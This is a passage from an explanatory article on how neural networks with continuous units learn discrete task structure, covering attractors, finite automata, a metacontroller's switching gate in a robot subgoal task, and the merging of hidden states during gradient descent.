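# How neural networks with continuous units learn discrete task structure, and how it shows inside them

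## Discrete tasks and continuous networks

Artificial neural networks are typically built from *continuous units*, whose activity can take any value in some range, and training changes the strengths of the connections between units by small amounts. Many tasks that people train networks on have *discrete task structure*, meaning they divide into a finite set of parts, with rules for moving from one part to the next, as a recipe divides into steps. In some networks trained on such tasks, the internal activity behaves as if it were divided into the same parts, and switches sharply from one to another. Researchers disagree about where this sharpness comes from, and in some cases about whether it is really there.

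### A robot and four coloured squares

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that combines discrete goals with continuous inputs and outputs. A simulated four-legged robot stands on a floor of four by four cells, of which four are coloured and one is a wall. The robot has to step on certain colours in a certain order, such as blue and then red, within 500 time steps. The attempt fails if it steps on a wrong colour or walks into the wall. At each time step, the network controlling the robot outputs eight real numbers, which are the torques on its eight joints. The inputs are also real numbers, giving readings from the robot's body, its position on the floor, and the positions of the wall and the coloured cells relative to it. These numbers don't include the required order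 of colours or the colour the robot is currently heading for.

One attempt is a long smooth curve when described in torques, but only two items long when described in colours. "Reach blue" is a *subgoal*, one part of a longer task, and the behaviour that pursues it is an *abstract action*, because many different torque sequences would carry it out. A task whose parts are themselves made of smaller actions has a *hierarchy*. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of learning methods that exploit hierarchy, gives the everyday example of people moving their muscles every few milliseconds while also deciding what to eat for lunch. A good decomposition lets a learner reuse the solution to one part without needing to know how it works inside, and combine several solutions for a new task. A bad one makes the task harder, as when a ready-made skill for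 opening doors, the survey's example, fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

According to the survey, the best possible behaviour can always be expressed as single low-level actions, without grouping them into larger parts. A network that drives the robot has to keep some record of which colours it has already visited, but that record need not be divided into separate pieces. Success at a task with parts is therefore weak evidence that the network has parts inside.

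### Where the parts could be

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one item at a time. Its *hidden state* is the list of numbers it passes from each step to the next. At step t, the network takes the input x(t), computes the hidden state h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), and computes its output from h(t).

Transformers, the design behind most language models, are stacks of layers that share a running vector called the *residual stream*. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe how each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the encoded input and everything earlier layers added. A third design, the *state-space model*, is a recurrent network whose update is linear in the hidden state, which makes it efficient to train on long sequences. Kobayashi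 and colleagues used a state-space model for the robot and a transformer for a simpler version in which a dot moves in four directions on a grid. Both networks learned to predict the next action in recordings of an agent performing the tasks.

The networks learn by *gradient descent*. Let F(θ) be a network's error as a function of its connection strengths θ. Each training step replaces θ by θ − η∇F(θ), where ∇F(θ) is the list of the error's slopes with respect to each connection strength and η is a small step size. This method has trouble with hard yes-or-no decisions, such as a function that gives 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizable memory recurrent units*, note that the slope of such a function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, so it doesn't indicate which way to change θ. They still use these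 functions in their network, but during training they substitute the slope of a smooth function of similar shape. A network with only continuous units avoids this problem, but it has no discrete parts built in.

The robot's current subgoal is a *latent variable*, meaning that the data do not contain it, though someone watching the robot walk could often guess it. In *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023) reserve the term "latent representation" for something a modeller designs to capture a particular aspect of the data, so an arbitrary hidden layer does not count. Without labels for such a representation, the part of the model that infers it can learn only indirectly, from how its guesses change the downstream error. The network that predicts the robot's actions gets even less guidance, because its designers did not build in a representation of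 the subgoal.

### Odd and even

The standard description of a discrete process is the *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states, one of them the starting state, and a fixed rule for moving between them on each input symbol. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) uses one of the smallest useful examples, a machine that reads zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It has two states, which are enough for a string of any length. A 1 moves it to the other state and a 0 leaves it where it is, so the input 1, 0, 1, 1 produces odd, odd, even, odd. The robot's task can also be described as a finite automaton. If the input symbol is the colour of each square the robot steps on, "blue then red" needs four states: waiting for blue, waiting for red, finished, and failed.

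A recurrent network reading the same digits is not limited to so few states. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, and the network could reach a different hidden state after each one. Van Rossem and Saxe count two strings as one state only if they lead to the same hidden state. If the same digits then follow both strings, the network goes through the same hidden states and gives the same outputs. Once enough strings share hidden states that every further digit leads to a state already reached, the network is a finite automaton. Its behaviour is then fixed for strings of every length, which is how networks that van Rossem and Saxe trained only on short strings could stay correct at length 10,000.

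### How a continuous unit can hold one bit

Exact coincidence sounds like a lot to ask of real numbers, but a single unit is enough to show how they can behave like a switch. The function tanh is S-shaped and squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Let a unit feed its own activity back to itself according to

h(next) = tanh(2h).

If the activity starts at 0.5, it goes to 0.76, then 0.91, then 0.95, and settles near 0.96. If it starts at 0.1, it takes a few more steps to settle at the same value. If it starts at any negative number, it settles near −0.96. These two resting values are *attractors*, states that the activity returns to after a small disturbance. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it, here all the positive numbers for one and all the negative numbers for the other. Zero is also a resting value, but it is unstable, so even a tiny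 disturbance sends the activity away from it.

The slope of the curve explains the difference. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) gives the general condition. For a single unit, nearby values move towards a resting value if the slope there is between −1 and 1. At zero, the slope of tanh(2h) is 2, so a small deviation doubles at each step. Near 0.96, the slope is about 0.17, so each step shrinks a small deviation to roughly a sixth of its size. The unit's activity remains a real number, but its sign stores one bit indefinitely.

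This ability disappears when the feedback weight is 0.5 instead of 2. Activity that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.24, 0.12 and then 0.06, and activity from any other start, positive or negative, also decays to zero. De Geeter and colleagues call this fading memory, in which the activity reflects its starting value only for a while. Two or more stable states give persistent memory.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, had analysed the same kind of unit with an outside input added inside the tanh. For any feedback weight above 1, there is a critical input size above which an input flips the sign of the activity if it lasts long enough. Smaller inputs never do, however long they last. For a weight of 2, the critical size is about 0.53. An input of 0.3 shifts a unit resting at −0.96 only to about −0.91, but an input of 1 carries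 it past zero in three steps, and it then climbs to the positive attractor without further input.

Continuous units can hold discrete information, but Bengio and colleagues were pessimistic about whether gradient descent would find such a solution. Shrinking deviations protects a stored bit, but it also makes the effect of early inputs on the final error shrink exponentially with time. The slopes that gradient descent follows measure this effect, so they shrink too. In the researchers' trials, the unit had to store a bit during the first three steps and hold it against noise. As the sequences grew longer, training failed from most starting values.

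### Four meanings of "discrete"

Researchers use the word for at least four different things, and a network can have one of them without the rest.

The weakest is *separate clusters*, where the hidden states form groups with gaps between them, perhaps one group for "odd" and one for "even". Clusters in past activity do not guarantee where the activity will go next. Tiňo and colleagues discuss networks that go wrong on long strings even though an analyst can still extract the correct automaton from them.

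An *attractor* pulls nearby states back towards it, which a cluster need not do. Consider a unit that starts at 1, multiplies its activity by −1 when it reads a 1, and leaves it alone when it reads a 0. It solves the odd-even task perfectly, and its states form two clusters, at 1 and −1. But if noise moves it to 1.1, it will alternate between 1.1 and −1.1 from then on, and the next error will add to this one. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves that *affine* networks cannot correct errors along any of the directions that separate the states. These networks update the hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a vector, both of which depend only on the input. To see why the result holds in one dimension, take a string of inputs, such as two ones, that should return every state to itself. The graph of the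 combined update is a straight line, so if the update leaves two different points in place, it leaves every point in place, including those displaced by errors. A curved function such as tanh doesn't have this limitation, because it can hold two points fixed and still be shallow around each, so that small errors shrink.

Chung and colleagues also measured how this affects accuracy on longer sequences. They trained networks on sequences of up to 60 steps and looked for the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy stayed at 90 per cent or more. Networks with tanh feedback reached 1,000 on all three tasks. Seven of the eleven affine designs also reached 1,000 on odd-even in at least one version, but none got beyond 400 on counting in sixes. The affine networks fail because their clusters slowly spread. Hidden states become hard to tell apart when their average distance from the centre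 of their own cluster exceeds half the smallest distance between two centres. A long run of correct answers on an easy task is therefore poor evidence for attractors, and a much better test is to perturb the hidden state and see whether it returns.

The network that predicts the robot's actions is a state-space model, and De Geeter and colleagues class state-space models among the networks that have only one stable state for a given input. So if this network is discrete in some sense, attractors in its recurrent layers are probably not the reason.

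*Abrupt switching* concerns the timing of changes in a network's state. Suppose a network keeps a vector z and updates it by z(next) = β × candidate + (1 − β) × z, where the *switching gate* β is a number between 0 and 1. If β stays at 0.1, z drifts towards the candidates, but if β is 0 for forty steps and then 1 for one step, z stays fixed and then jumps to the current candidate. That candidate may lie anywhere in a continuous space, so abrupt switching does not imply that z has a finite set of values.

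The most demanding meaning is *a variable with finitely many values that the network uses*. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a variable from a network's activations, can show that information about the subgoal is present, but not that the network uses it. Testing for use requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations made to see what they cause. If changing "blue" to "red" inside the network makes the robot turn round and walk to the red square, the variable has a causal role. To find out whether the variable is discrete, a researcher also needs to test settings halfway between the two colours. The variable is discrete if the robot still heads for one square or the other, and graded if it heads for a point between them.

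### How much help the network gets

Experiments also differ in how much of the discrete structure the trainers supply. The table runs from the most help to the least.

| What the network gets | What this gives away | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the subgoals | The parts, and when each is active | The colour to head for, named at every step |
| A cue naming the task | Which task is on, but not its parts | An extra input that is 1 for "blue then red" and 0 for "red then blue" |
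| Discrete target outputs | The set of possible answers | "Odd" or "even" after each digit |
| Discrete inputs | Where one event ends and the next begins | A string of zeros and ones |
| None of these | Nothing directly about the parts | Body readings and positions in, joint torques out |

One experiment can combine several kinds of help. The odd-even task has discrete inputs and discrete targets, but the network isn't told that two internal states are enough. The robot belongs in the bottom row, with some reservations, because its inputs already list the coloured squares as separate objects. The recordings it learned from also came from another agent, which Kobayashi and colleagues had trained with a hint for every cell, one of four compass directions along the shortest path. The predicting network never received the hints, but they shaped the behaviour it learned to predict.

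This scale matters for every experiment on the subject, because a network cannot discover parts that its trainers have already given it.

There are four competing views on whether continuous networks learn discrete structure, and why. Kobayashi and colleagues hold that networks learn it through training, even when every unit is continuous and nobody labels the parts of the task. Others think that a network's internal representation of the task context stays graded, even though its behaviour can look sharp. A more sceptical view is that the discrete states come from the analysis, since a researcher who sorts smooth activity into a fixed number of groups will always find that many. The fourth view attributes the structure to the network's design, because switching gates and limits on the flow of information may favour a few sharp switches even before training.

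## The view that training discovers discrete subgoals

Kobayashi and colleagues make the most direct claim that training can discover discrete structure. They write that their networks, despite having only continuous units, "discovered the underlying discrete latent task structure" of the robot task and the simpler grid task. As far as they know, nobody had studied this before in a continuous environment with a hidden hierarchy of subgoals.

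Their experiment has two stages. The first produces the action-predicting network already described, called the *base model*. In the second, the researchers freeze the base model, so its connection strengths no longer change, and train another network, the *metacontroller*, to steer it from inside. Most of the evidence that training discovers discrete subgoals comes from a switching gate in the metacontroller, which could have taken any value between 0 and 1 but ended up close to either 0 or 1.

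Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, usually describe a long-lasting action as an *option*. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) defines an option by three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy that picks the actions while it lasts, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For the subgoal "reach blue", the option could start anywhere, the policy would walk towards the blue square, and the probability of stopping would be 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere. Some earlier methods learn options from recordings by encoding segments of them as skills. But if nobody has marked where one segment ends and the next begins, the method has to work that out too.

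### Two tasks with the same pattern

The grid world has seven by seven cells, of which eight are coloured and four are walls. The layout is random in each attempt. The agent moves one cell north, south, east or west at each step, and has 100 steps to visit certain colours in a certain order. With the colours numbered 0 to 7, the subgoals are the pairs 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7. Each recorded task consists of three pairs, such as 0-1, then 4-5, then 2-3.

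In the robot's world, each recorded task has three subgoals, and each subgoal is a single colour. The layout is again random, as is the robot's starting direction.

There are sixteen recorded tasks in each environment, and the two lists have the same pattern. Only two subgoals can follow any given subgoal:

| Grid world: after this pair | comes | Robot: after this colour | comes |
|---|---|---|---|
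| 0-1 | 4-5 or 6-7 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| 2-3 | 0-1 or 6-7 | 1 | 0 or 3 |
| 4-5 | 0-1 or 2-3 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 6-7 | 2-3 or 4-5 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Four possible first subgoals and two choices at each of the next two steps give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 tasks. Other orders, such as 0-1 followed by 2-3, never occur in the recordings, and Kobayashi and colleagues kept them for a later test.

This pattern makes it possible to find the subgoals without labels. In the grid world, nothing on the floor marks colours 0 and 1 as a pair. But the agent always goes from colour 0 to colour 1, and from there it may go to 4 or 6, so the recordings become harder to predict at the end of a pair.

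### What the base model learns

For the grid world, the researchers calculated the shortest paths exactly and recorded an agent following them. The robot recordings came from the agent trained with compass hints, which completed about 80 per cent of these tasks, so some recordings end in failure. Neither set of recordings has labels for the current subgoal or for the points where it changes.

At each step t, the base model receives the observations so far, o(1…t), and outputs a probability for each possible next action (a probability density in the robot's case, because torques are continuous). It also predicts the next observation. Training reduces the sum over all steps of

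−ln p(a(t) | o(1…t)) − λ ln p(o(t+1) | o(1…t)),

where a(t) is the action in the recording and λ sets how much the observations count. If the model gives the recorded move a probability of 0.9, the first term is 0.11. If it gives 0.5, the term is 0.69.

Tracking the subgoal helps to reduce this loss. Suppose the grid agent has just finished the pair 0-1, with colour 4 to the north and colour 6 to the south. If the recordings contain both continuations equally often, the best prediction for the next move is 0.5 for north and 0.5 for south. Once the agent has moved a few cells north, colour 4 is clearly the target, and a model that tracks the subgoal can predict the remaining moves with more confidence. The base model reads only the past, so it can at most estimate the subgoal and update that estimate as the agent moves.

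Kobayashi and colleagues trained ten base models for each environment, each starting from different random connection strengths. The grid-world transformers have six layers, the robot's state-space models have eight, and both have a residual stream of 256 numbers. Linear probes could recover some information about the subgoal from the trained transformers.

### How the metacontroller steers

The metacontroller sits halfway up the layers of the frozen base model. It reads the residual stream e(t) at that point, changes it, and passes the result to the next layer. At each time step it goes through the following steps:

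1. An encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of eight numbers. Its inputs are the current activations e(t), a summary of the past activations, and a summary of the activations from the whole recording, including those after time t.
2. The metacontroller draws eight numbers at random from normal distributions with these means and variances. They form the *candidate code*.
3. A switching unit computes the gate β(t) from the current activations, the summary of the past, and the code from the previous step. It receives nothing from the future.
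4. The gate mixes the candidate with the previous code to give the current *controller code* z(t):

   z(t) = β(t) × candidate + (1 − β(t)) × z(t−1).
5. A decoder turns z(t) into a matrix U(t), and the metacontroller replaces e(t) by e(t) + U(t)e(t).

The encoder needs to see later steps because a subgoal often becomes clear only late. An agent's first steps towards a red cell may not show whether it is heading there or to a green cell in the same direction. In training, the rest of the recording shows which one it was heading for. The switching unit must work without this information because there are no future steps to look at when the metacontroller controls a live agent.

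The last step allows one fixed code to produce a long and varied movement. In a made-up example, the residual stream has only two numbers, the first for how strongly the robot turns right and the second for how far to the right the blue square is. U adds half of the second number to the first. If the square is 3 units to the right, U adds 1.5 to the turn. If the robot overshoots and the square is 2 units to the left, the second number is −2 and U subtracts 1. The same matrix turns the robot towards blue in both cases. The robot's real matrices are 256 by 256, but the decoder still computes each one from only eight numbers.

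While the gate stays closed, the code and the matrix stay fixed, and the base model with this matrix added acts as an option's policy. The option terminates when the gate opens.

### Why holding a code needs a gate very close to zero

The gate changes the code gradually, whereas an option's termination condition ends the option all at once. An option that stops with probability 0.02 at each step has a 45 per cent chance of still running, fully intact, after 40 steps. A gate of 0.02 replaces 2 per cent of the code at every step, so after 40 steps the code is certain to be a mixture that is only 45 per cent original.

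If the gate stays at a constant value β, a fraction (1 − β)ⁿ of the old code remains after n steps. The robot has up to 500 steps for three colours, so it may need to hold a code for well over a hundred steps.

| Gate at every step | Old code left after 40 steps | Old code left after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 45% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 96% | 86% |

Suppose one of the eight numbers in the code for "reach blue" is 2, and the candidates in the following steps are random noise averaging zero. After 40 steps, the number shrinks to about 0.9 with a gate of 0.02, but only to about 1.9 with a gate of 0.001. Only the smaller gate preserves the subgoal, even though the two values differ by just 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

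To replace a code quickly, the gate has to open fully. If it opens to 0.5 for a single step and then closes, the metacontroller holds a code halfway between "reach blue" and "reach red". The decoder will turn this code into some matrix, but that matrix may not make the robot do anything useful.

However, the arithmetic alone does not force the gate to the extremes. If the encoder produces the same code at every step, mixing it with the old one changes nothing, whatever the gate's value. A metacontroller could therefore hold "reach blue" for 40 steps with its gate fully open, as long as the encoder produced that code at each step. Whether it does so depends on what the training rewards.

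### The training objective

The metacontroller trains on recordings of the same tasks, still without labels. Its loss is the sum over all steps of

−ln p(a(t) | o(1…t), z(1…t)) + α × D(t).

The first term is again the error in predicting the recorded action, but now the base model makes the prediction while the metacontroller steers it. The metacontroller can improve on the base model because its encoder also receives the future part of the recording. In the example with colour 4 to the north and colour 6 to the south, the rest of the recording shows that the agent will go north, and the code can carry this information before the agent has moved.

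Without a limit, the encoder could use the code to pass on every detail of the coming actions, and the subgoal would be lost among them. The second term sets such a limit, or *bottleneck*. D(t) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of the candidate code is from a fixed reference, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number. For one number with mean μ and variance σ², it equals

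½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A candidate drawn from the reference distribution has zero penalty, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the recording. A candidate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3. The penalty for a code is the sum of the penalties for its eight numbers, and the factor α sets the weight of this total relative to prediction errors. The researchers tried seven values of α between 0 and 1.

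Neither term measures how often the gate opens or pushes its value towards 0 or 1. Kobayashi and colleagues stress this because earlier methods for learning options often rely on an explicit penalty for switching. CompILE, an earlier method they adapted for comparison, also divides unlabelled recordings into segments, but unlike the metacontroller, it requires the user to supply an expected rate of switching and a maximum number of segments.

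Switching is still penalized. The penalty D(t) applies at every step regardless of the gate's value, so proposing "reach blue" 40 times incurs a larger total penalty than proposing it once and holding it behind a closed gate. The view that discreteness comes from the design builds on this difference.

The researchers also derived the objective from a probabilistic model in which the gate is either exactly 0, which keeps the current code, or exactly 1, which replaces it with a new one. They then allowed values in between because this made training more stable. So they had a switch in mind, although the gate they trained could settle on intermediate values.

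### What the gate learned to do

After training, the gate stayed close to 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the agent moved on to a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call this behaviour "quasi-binary" and the resulting division of the robot's recordings "essentially perfect". They found the same pattern in the grid world, where the base model is a transformer rather than a state-space model.

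The result is impressive because the recordings could have been divided in many other ways. On the way to one square, a walking robot repeats a cycle of leg movements many times, crosses the borders of uncoloured cells, and may have to turn a corner to get round the wall. The gate could have opened at any of these events, but it opened at the changes of subgoal. The grid world provides an even better comparison. To follow the subgoals there, the gate has to stay closed when the agent reaches the first colour of a pair and open when it reaches the second. In both cases the agent reaches a coloured square, and the only difference is how predictable the next target is. A gate that treats them differently must therefore be responding to a regularity in the behaviour, not just to coloured squares.

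The published evidence for the alignment is a set of plots. For each environment, the researchers plot the gate's value at every step against the true subgoal for three example attempts. They give no summary score, such as the share of subgoal changes at which the gate opened within five steps, or the share of openings that came at the wrong time. In a related analysis of many training runs, they judged by hand which switching patterns matched the subgoals.

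Chance alone could not plausibly produce even a few well-aligned examples. If an attempt lasts 300 steps and contains two changes of subgoal, a gate that opened twice at random would open within five steps of both changes only about once in 370 attempts. But the plots can't show how typical these examples are. The researchers trained 210 metacontrollers per environment, three for each combination of ten base models and seven values of α, and not every value of α led to openings that matched the subgoals. They don't report how many of the runs at a good value succeeded, or how often a successful run missed a change.

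There is some sign that others can reproduce the result. The developers of an independent open-source version, *metacontroller-pytorch* on PyPI, credit a contributor, Diego Calanzone, with replicating an interpretable division into segments on BabyAI, a different grid world. They give no numbers either. Their code includes an optional loss term, borrowed from work on dividing sequences into chunks, that affects how often a new chunk starts. The developers don't specify whether Calanzone used this term. If he did, the replication would not test whether the gate becomes sharp without a penalty on switching.

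The plots support abrupt switching, one of the four meanings of "discrete" set out earlier, but they don't show that the controller code has a finite number of values. The code is a list of eight real numbers drawn partly at random, so two codes for "reach blue" will normally differ a little. The gate doesn't turn the codes into attractors either, because when it is fully closed, the update copies the old code along with any disturbance. Kobayashi and colleagues have evidence that a code for one colour can redirect the robot in the middle of an attempt, but this concerns what the codes do, not how many distinct ones there are.

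The case that *training* produced the structure also depends on the base model. The metacontroller reads only the base model's activations and acts only through its remaining layers. If prediction had not already organised those activations by subgoal, a short code would have little existing structure to use. Two findings support this reasoning. When the researchers gave the metacontroller the true subgoals as codes, it generally steered grid-world models better if those models had trained longer on prediction. When the researchers trained the base model and the metacontroller together instead of freezing the base model, the switching usually no longer matched the subgoals, which the view based on design also has to explain.

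### What the experimenters supplied

The robot experiment involved little supervision, and the grid world slightly more because its inputs and actions are themselves discrete. But the experimenters still supplied more of the structure than the absence of labels suggests.

The researchers' most basic contribution was to build the tasks out of subgoals. They chose four parts, fixed which parts could follow which, and recorded agents carrying out the resulting sequences. The tasks therefore had a correct answer to find, and that answer was the main thing about the future that could not be predicted from the past. Behaviour outside the laboratory may not have such an answer. A person cooking dinner may start on the sauce while still chopping vegetables, and two observers could reasonably disagree about when one part ended and the next began.

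The robot's squares also have sharp borders. The robot counts as having reached blue at the time step when its centre crosses into the blue cell. The compass hints gave one direction per cell, so the recorded agent's heading tends to change at borders too. The observations include the robot's position within its current cell, which jumps from one end of its range to the other whenever the robot crosses a border. So although the torques and joint angles are continuous, each subgoal ends with a discrete event that coincides with a jump in the network's input. This makes the gate's sudden opening less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the gate stays closed at the other borders, where the same input jumps in the same way.

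The quality of the recordings also mattered. When the researchers added random moves to the grid-world recordings, the base models still learned representations that a metacontroller with the true subgoals could use. Finding the subgoals without labels was more fragile and worked better the closer the recordings were to optimal behaviour, so for this stage the researchers used grid-world recordings without random moves. For the robot, they recorded the average action the trained agent would take in each situation, without its usual random variation. This probably helps because the encoder can look ahead. If the recordings contain random variation, the encoder can lower the prediction error by passing on what that variation will be, which leaves less space in the code for the subgoal. Clean recordings give the encoder little to pass on besides the subgoal.

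Kobayashi and colleagues have good evidence that a network can find the boundaries between subgoals without labels when the boundaries are sharp, the recordings are clean and the next subgoal is hard to predict. They did not test soft boundaries, such as a robot starting to turn towards red while still approaching blue. If the gate still jumped from 0 to 1 in such a task, it would be imposing a sharp boundary on a gradual change. If it opened slowly, that would suggest that the sharpness in the original experiment came from the task.

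## How gradient descent can produce discrete states and levels

Gradient descent changes connection strengths by small amounts, so it is not obvious how it could leave a network with separate internal states. The robot experiment doesn't explain this, because Kobayashi and colleagues mainly studied networks that had finished training. Other researchers have followed much smaller networks during training and can explain mathematically two ways that discrete structure forms. In one, hidden states that start out different move together until they coincide. In the other, a network learns the broad divisions in its data before the finer ones, with a sudden improvement at each stage.

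### Why hidden states merge

The first version comes from the odd-even network of van Rossem and Saxe, which stayed correct on strings of 10,000 digits after training on strings of up to ten. It has 100 recurrent ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They trained it by plain gradient descent on the squared error, with no penalty for complicated solutions. This training did not reward correct answers on longer strings or the use of few states. The network could have reached zero error by giving each of the 2,046 training strings a separate hidden state.

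Hidden states move closer together because the map from hidden state to output is continuous, so nearby states give similar outputs. For example, the strings 1011 and 0100 both contain an odd number of ones. Suppose their hidden states are close, and the network answers correctly after the first string but not after the second. Moving the second state towards the first brings its output closer to the correct answer. It also improves the answers to longer strings, because adding the same digits to both strings should lead to the same answer. Gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and for two nearby states this is often the direction that brings them together. If the second string were 0110, which has an even number of ones, the same move would make its answer worse.

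### The condition for a merger

To find out when such a pair merges completely, van Rossem and Saxe modelled two nearby hidden states and the N continuations that follow both strings in the training data. The two states can move freely. Smooth output maps, one for each continuation, stand in for the rest of the network, and near the two states the model treats these maps as straight lines. Gradient descent then leads to a final squared distance of

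d² = ½A_high + √(¼A_high² + A_low²).

A_low measures disagreement between the two strings. Its square is a constant k times the average squared difference between the outputs they require, so it is zero if they require the same output after every continuation. A_high depends on the start of training:

A_high = d²(start) − k × g(start),

where g is the average squared slope of the output maps along the line between the two states. The constant k is N times the ratio of two learning speeds, that of the states divided by that of the output maps. The states merge if A_low is zero and A_high is negative.

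The sign of A_high matters because a network can give two states the same output either by bringing them together or by flattening the output maps so that the difference between the states has no effect. Gradient descent does both at once. In the model, when two strings require the same outputs, d² and k × g fall by equal amounts until one reaches zero. If d² starts at 0.04 and k × g at 0.10, then A_high is −0.06. In this case d² reaches zero first and the states merge, so the formula gives −0.03 + 0.03 = 0. If the starting values are swapped, the output maps become flat first and the states stay permanently apart, at a squared distance of 0.06.

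Now suppose A_high is again −0.06, but the two strings require different outputs after some continuations, so A_low is 0.05. The final squared distance is −0.03 + √(0.0009 + 0.0025), or about 0.028. The squared distance started at 0.04, so the states move a little closer together and then stop.

More training data make mergers easier because N is part of k. All the continuations act on the same two states, but each output map receives only its own share of the error signal, so the states move faster relative to the maps. Small initial weights help in a different way. If each recurrent step shrinks the differences between states, two long strings will start out with hidden states that are already very close. Van Rossem and Saxe summarise both effects in a rough condition,

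C < N × G^(n−m).

Here G, a number below 1, is the initial scale of the weights, m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation and C is an unknown constant. In the odd-even task n is zero, because the network answers after every digit. The factor G^(−m) rises from 8 for strings of three digits to 256 for strings of eight when G is 0.5, but only from 1.4 to 2.3 when G is 0.9. Under this condition, long strings should therefore merge before short ones, and with large initial weights there may be no mergers.

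### First a tree, then a finite machine

During training, the researchers repeatedly counted the network's states, treating two hidden states as one if the distance between them was below 1 per cent of the standard deviation of all hidden states. There were few states at first, because small weights put all strings close together. The number then grew until the states formed a complete tree that branched at every digit, which meant the network had in effect memorised each training string separately. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every further digit led to an existing state. The error on longer strings had not improved while the network was fitting the training data, but now it dropped suddenly, and at the same time for every length tested.

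The tree grows first because the hidden states move at different speeds. A ten-digit string passes through the recurrent connections ten times, so a small change in those connections moves its hidden state further than a two-digit string's. Two states that will eventually merge can therefore separate at first. In the trained network, this separation was more common between strings that differed more in length, as expected.

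All 103,460 pairs of strings that merged required the same outputs after every continuation. This is weak evidence for the theory, because a network that fits its training data could hardly merge any other pairs. Two strings that share a hidden state get the same answer, so merging an odd string with an even one would cause a training error. Which of the permissible pairs merged is more informative. Roughly a million pairs of training strings require the same outputs, so if the reported count comes from a single network, only about a tenth of them merged. Mergers occurred only when the shorter string was above a certain length, which supports the condition.

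Because so many permissible mergers never happen, the trained network has many more than two states. These states describe the task correctly, but most are redundant. A standard algorithm reduces them to the two-state machine for odd and even by combining states that give the same outputs for all later inputs.

Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network learned the training strings. Networks with too little data or initial weights that were too large kept their trees, and their accuracy on strings of 100 digits was 50 per cent, no better than chance. Accuracy jumped to 100 per cent across a sharp boundary. The same training method can therefore produce either a finite machine or a tree, depending on two settings that have nothing to do with the task's structure.

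The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the mergers are not a by-product of all states shrinking towards one point. Networks with tanh units gave similar results, as did networks trained on random automata of up to seven states. The 1 per cent tolerance means that the researchers measured near-coincidence, and such tolerances are one reason other researchers dispute automata extracted from networks. However, the accuracy at 10,000 digits is separate evidence, because the network would have failed long before then if the small remaining differences had grown from step to step.

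### Where merging fails or is uncertain

Some recurrent networks fit their training data but fail on longer inputs, even though they could represent an exact finite automaton for the task. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) describes this in affine networks. With the usual additive input, a vector added at each step, the networks learned sequences of length 32 but failed on longer ones. Without it, they learned the exact automaton and stayed correct to length 512. In another test, the networks started from an exact solution with the additive input set to zero. Training strengthened this input and destroyed the ability to handle longer sequences, so gradient descent can also lead away from an existing discrete solution. Networks of minimal width still contained the automaton after training, and setting the additive input to zero restored exact behaviour in 18 of 20 runs.

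*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes such failures to hidden states that the network never reached during training. Merging prevents this problem, since a network that has become a finite machine has no new states to reach. But a network that relies on a steadily changing quantity will reach new states on any long enough input. For example, in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), a transformer that reads positions in the string reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but was at chance by length 50.

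The evidence for merging in transformers is weak. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and found no clear mergers in its hidden activations. They did see states separate and then merge in the attention matrix, which sets how much each position takes from the others. But this depended on the tolerance they used to count states. With a much larger or smaller one, they counted either a single state or as many as possible throughout training. A transformer also has no recurrent update that could lead back to an earlier state, so it is unclear how mergers would turn it into a finite machine. These doubts apply to the grid-world experiment because its base model is a transformer.

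Another limit is that the odd-even task has discrete inputs and target outputs. Thousands of strings require exactly the same answers, which is why A_low can be exactly zero. Two walks towards the blue square will almost never require exactly the same torques, so if the formula still applied, the hidden states for similar walks would nearly merge. With A_high at −0.06 and A_low at 0.005, for example, two states that start 0.2 apart would end up about 0.02 apart (a squared distance of about 0.0004). The hidden states for "reach blue" could then form a tight cluster without coinciding. Van Rossem and Saxe did not test this case, and they warn that an automaton may be an incomplete description of a network that handles continuous data.

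### Learning in stages

The second version concerns the order in which a network learns. In *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), a linear network with one hidden layer is given the name of an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as being able to fly. Its output for input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are its two matrices of connection strengths. Although a single matrix could compute the same function, the hidden layer changes how the network learns, because the update gradient descent makes to each matrix depends on the current values of the other.

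The data form a table with a column for each item and a row for each property. The singular value decomposition splits this table into *modes*, each of which links a pattern across items to a pattern across properties. For example, one mode might link the difference between animals and plants to the properties that distinguish them. The *singular value* s of a mode measures its strength in the data.

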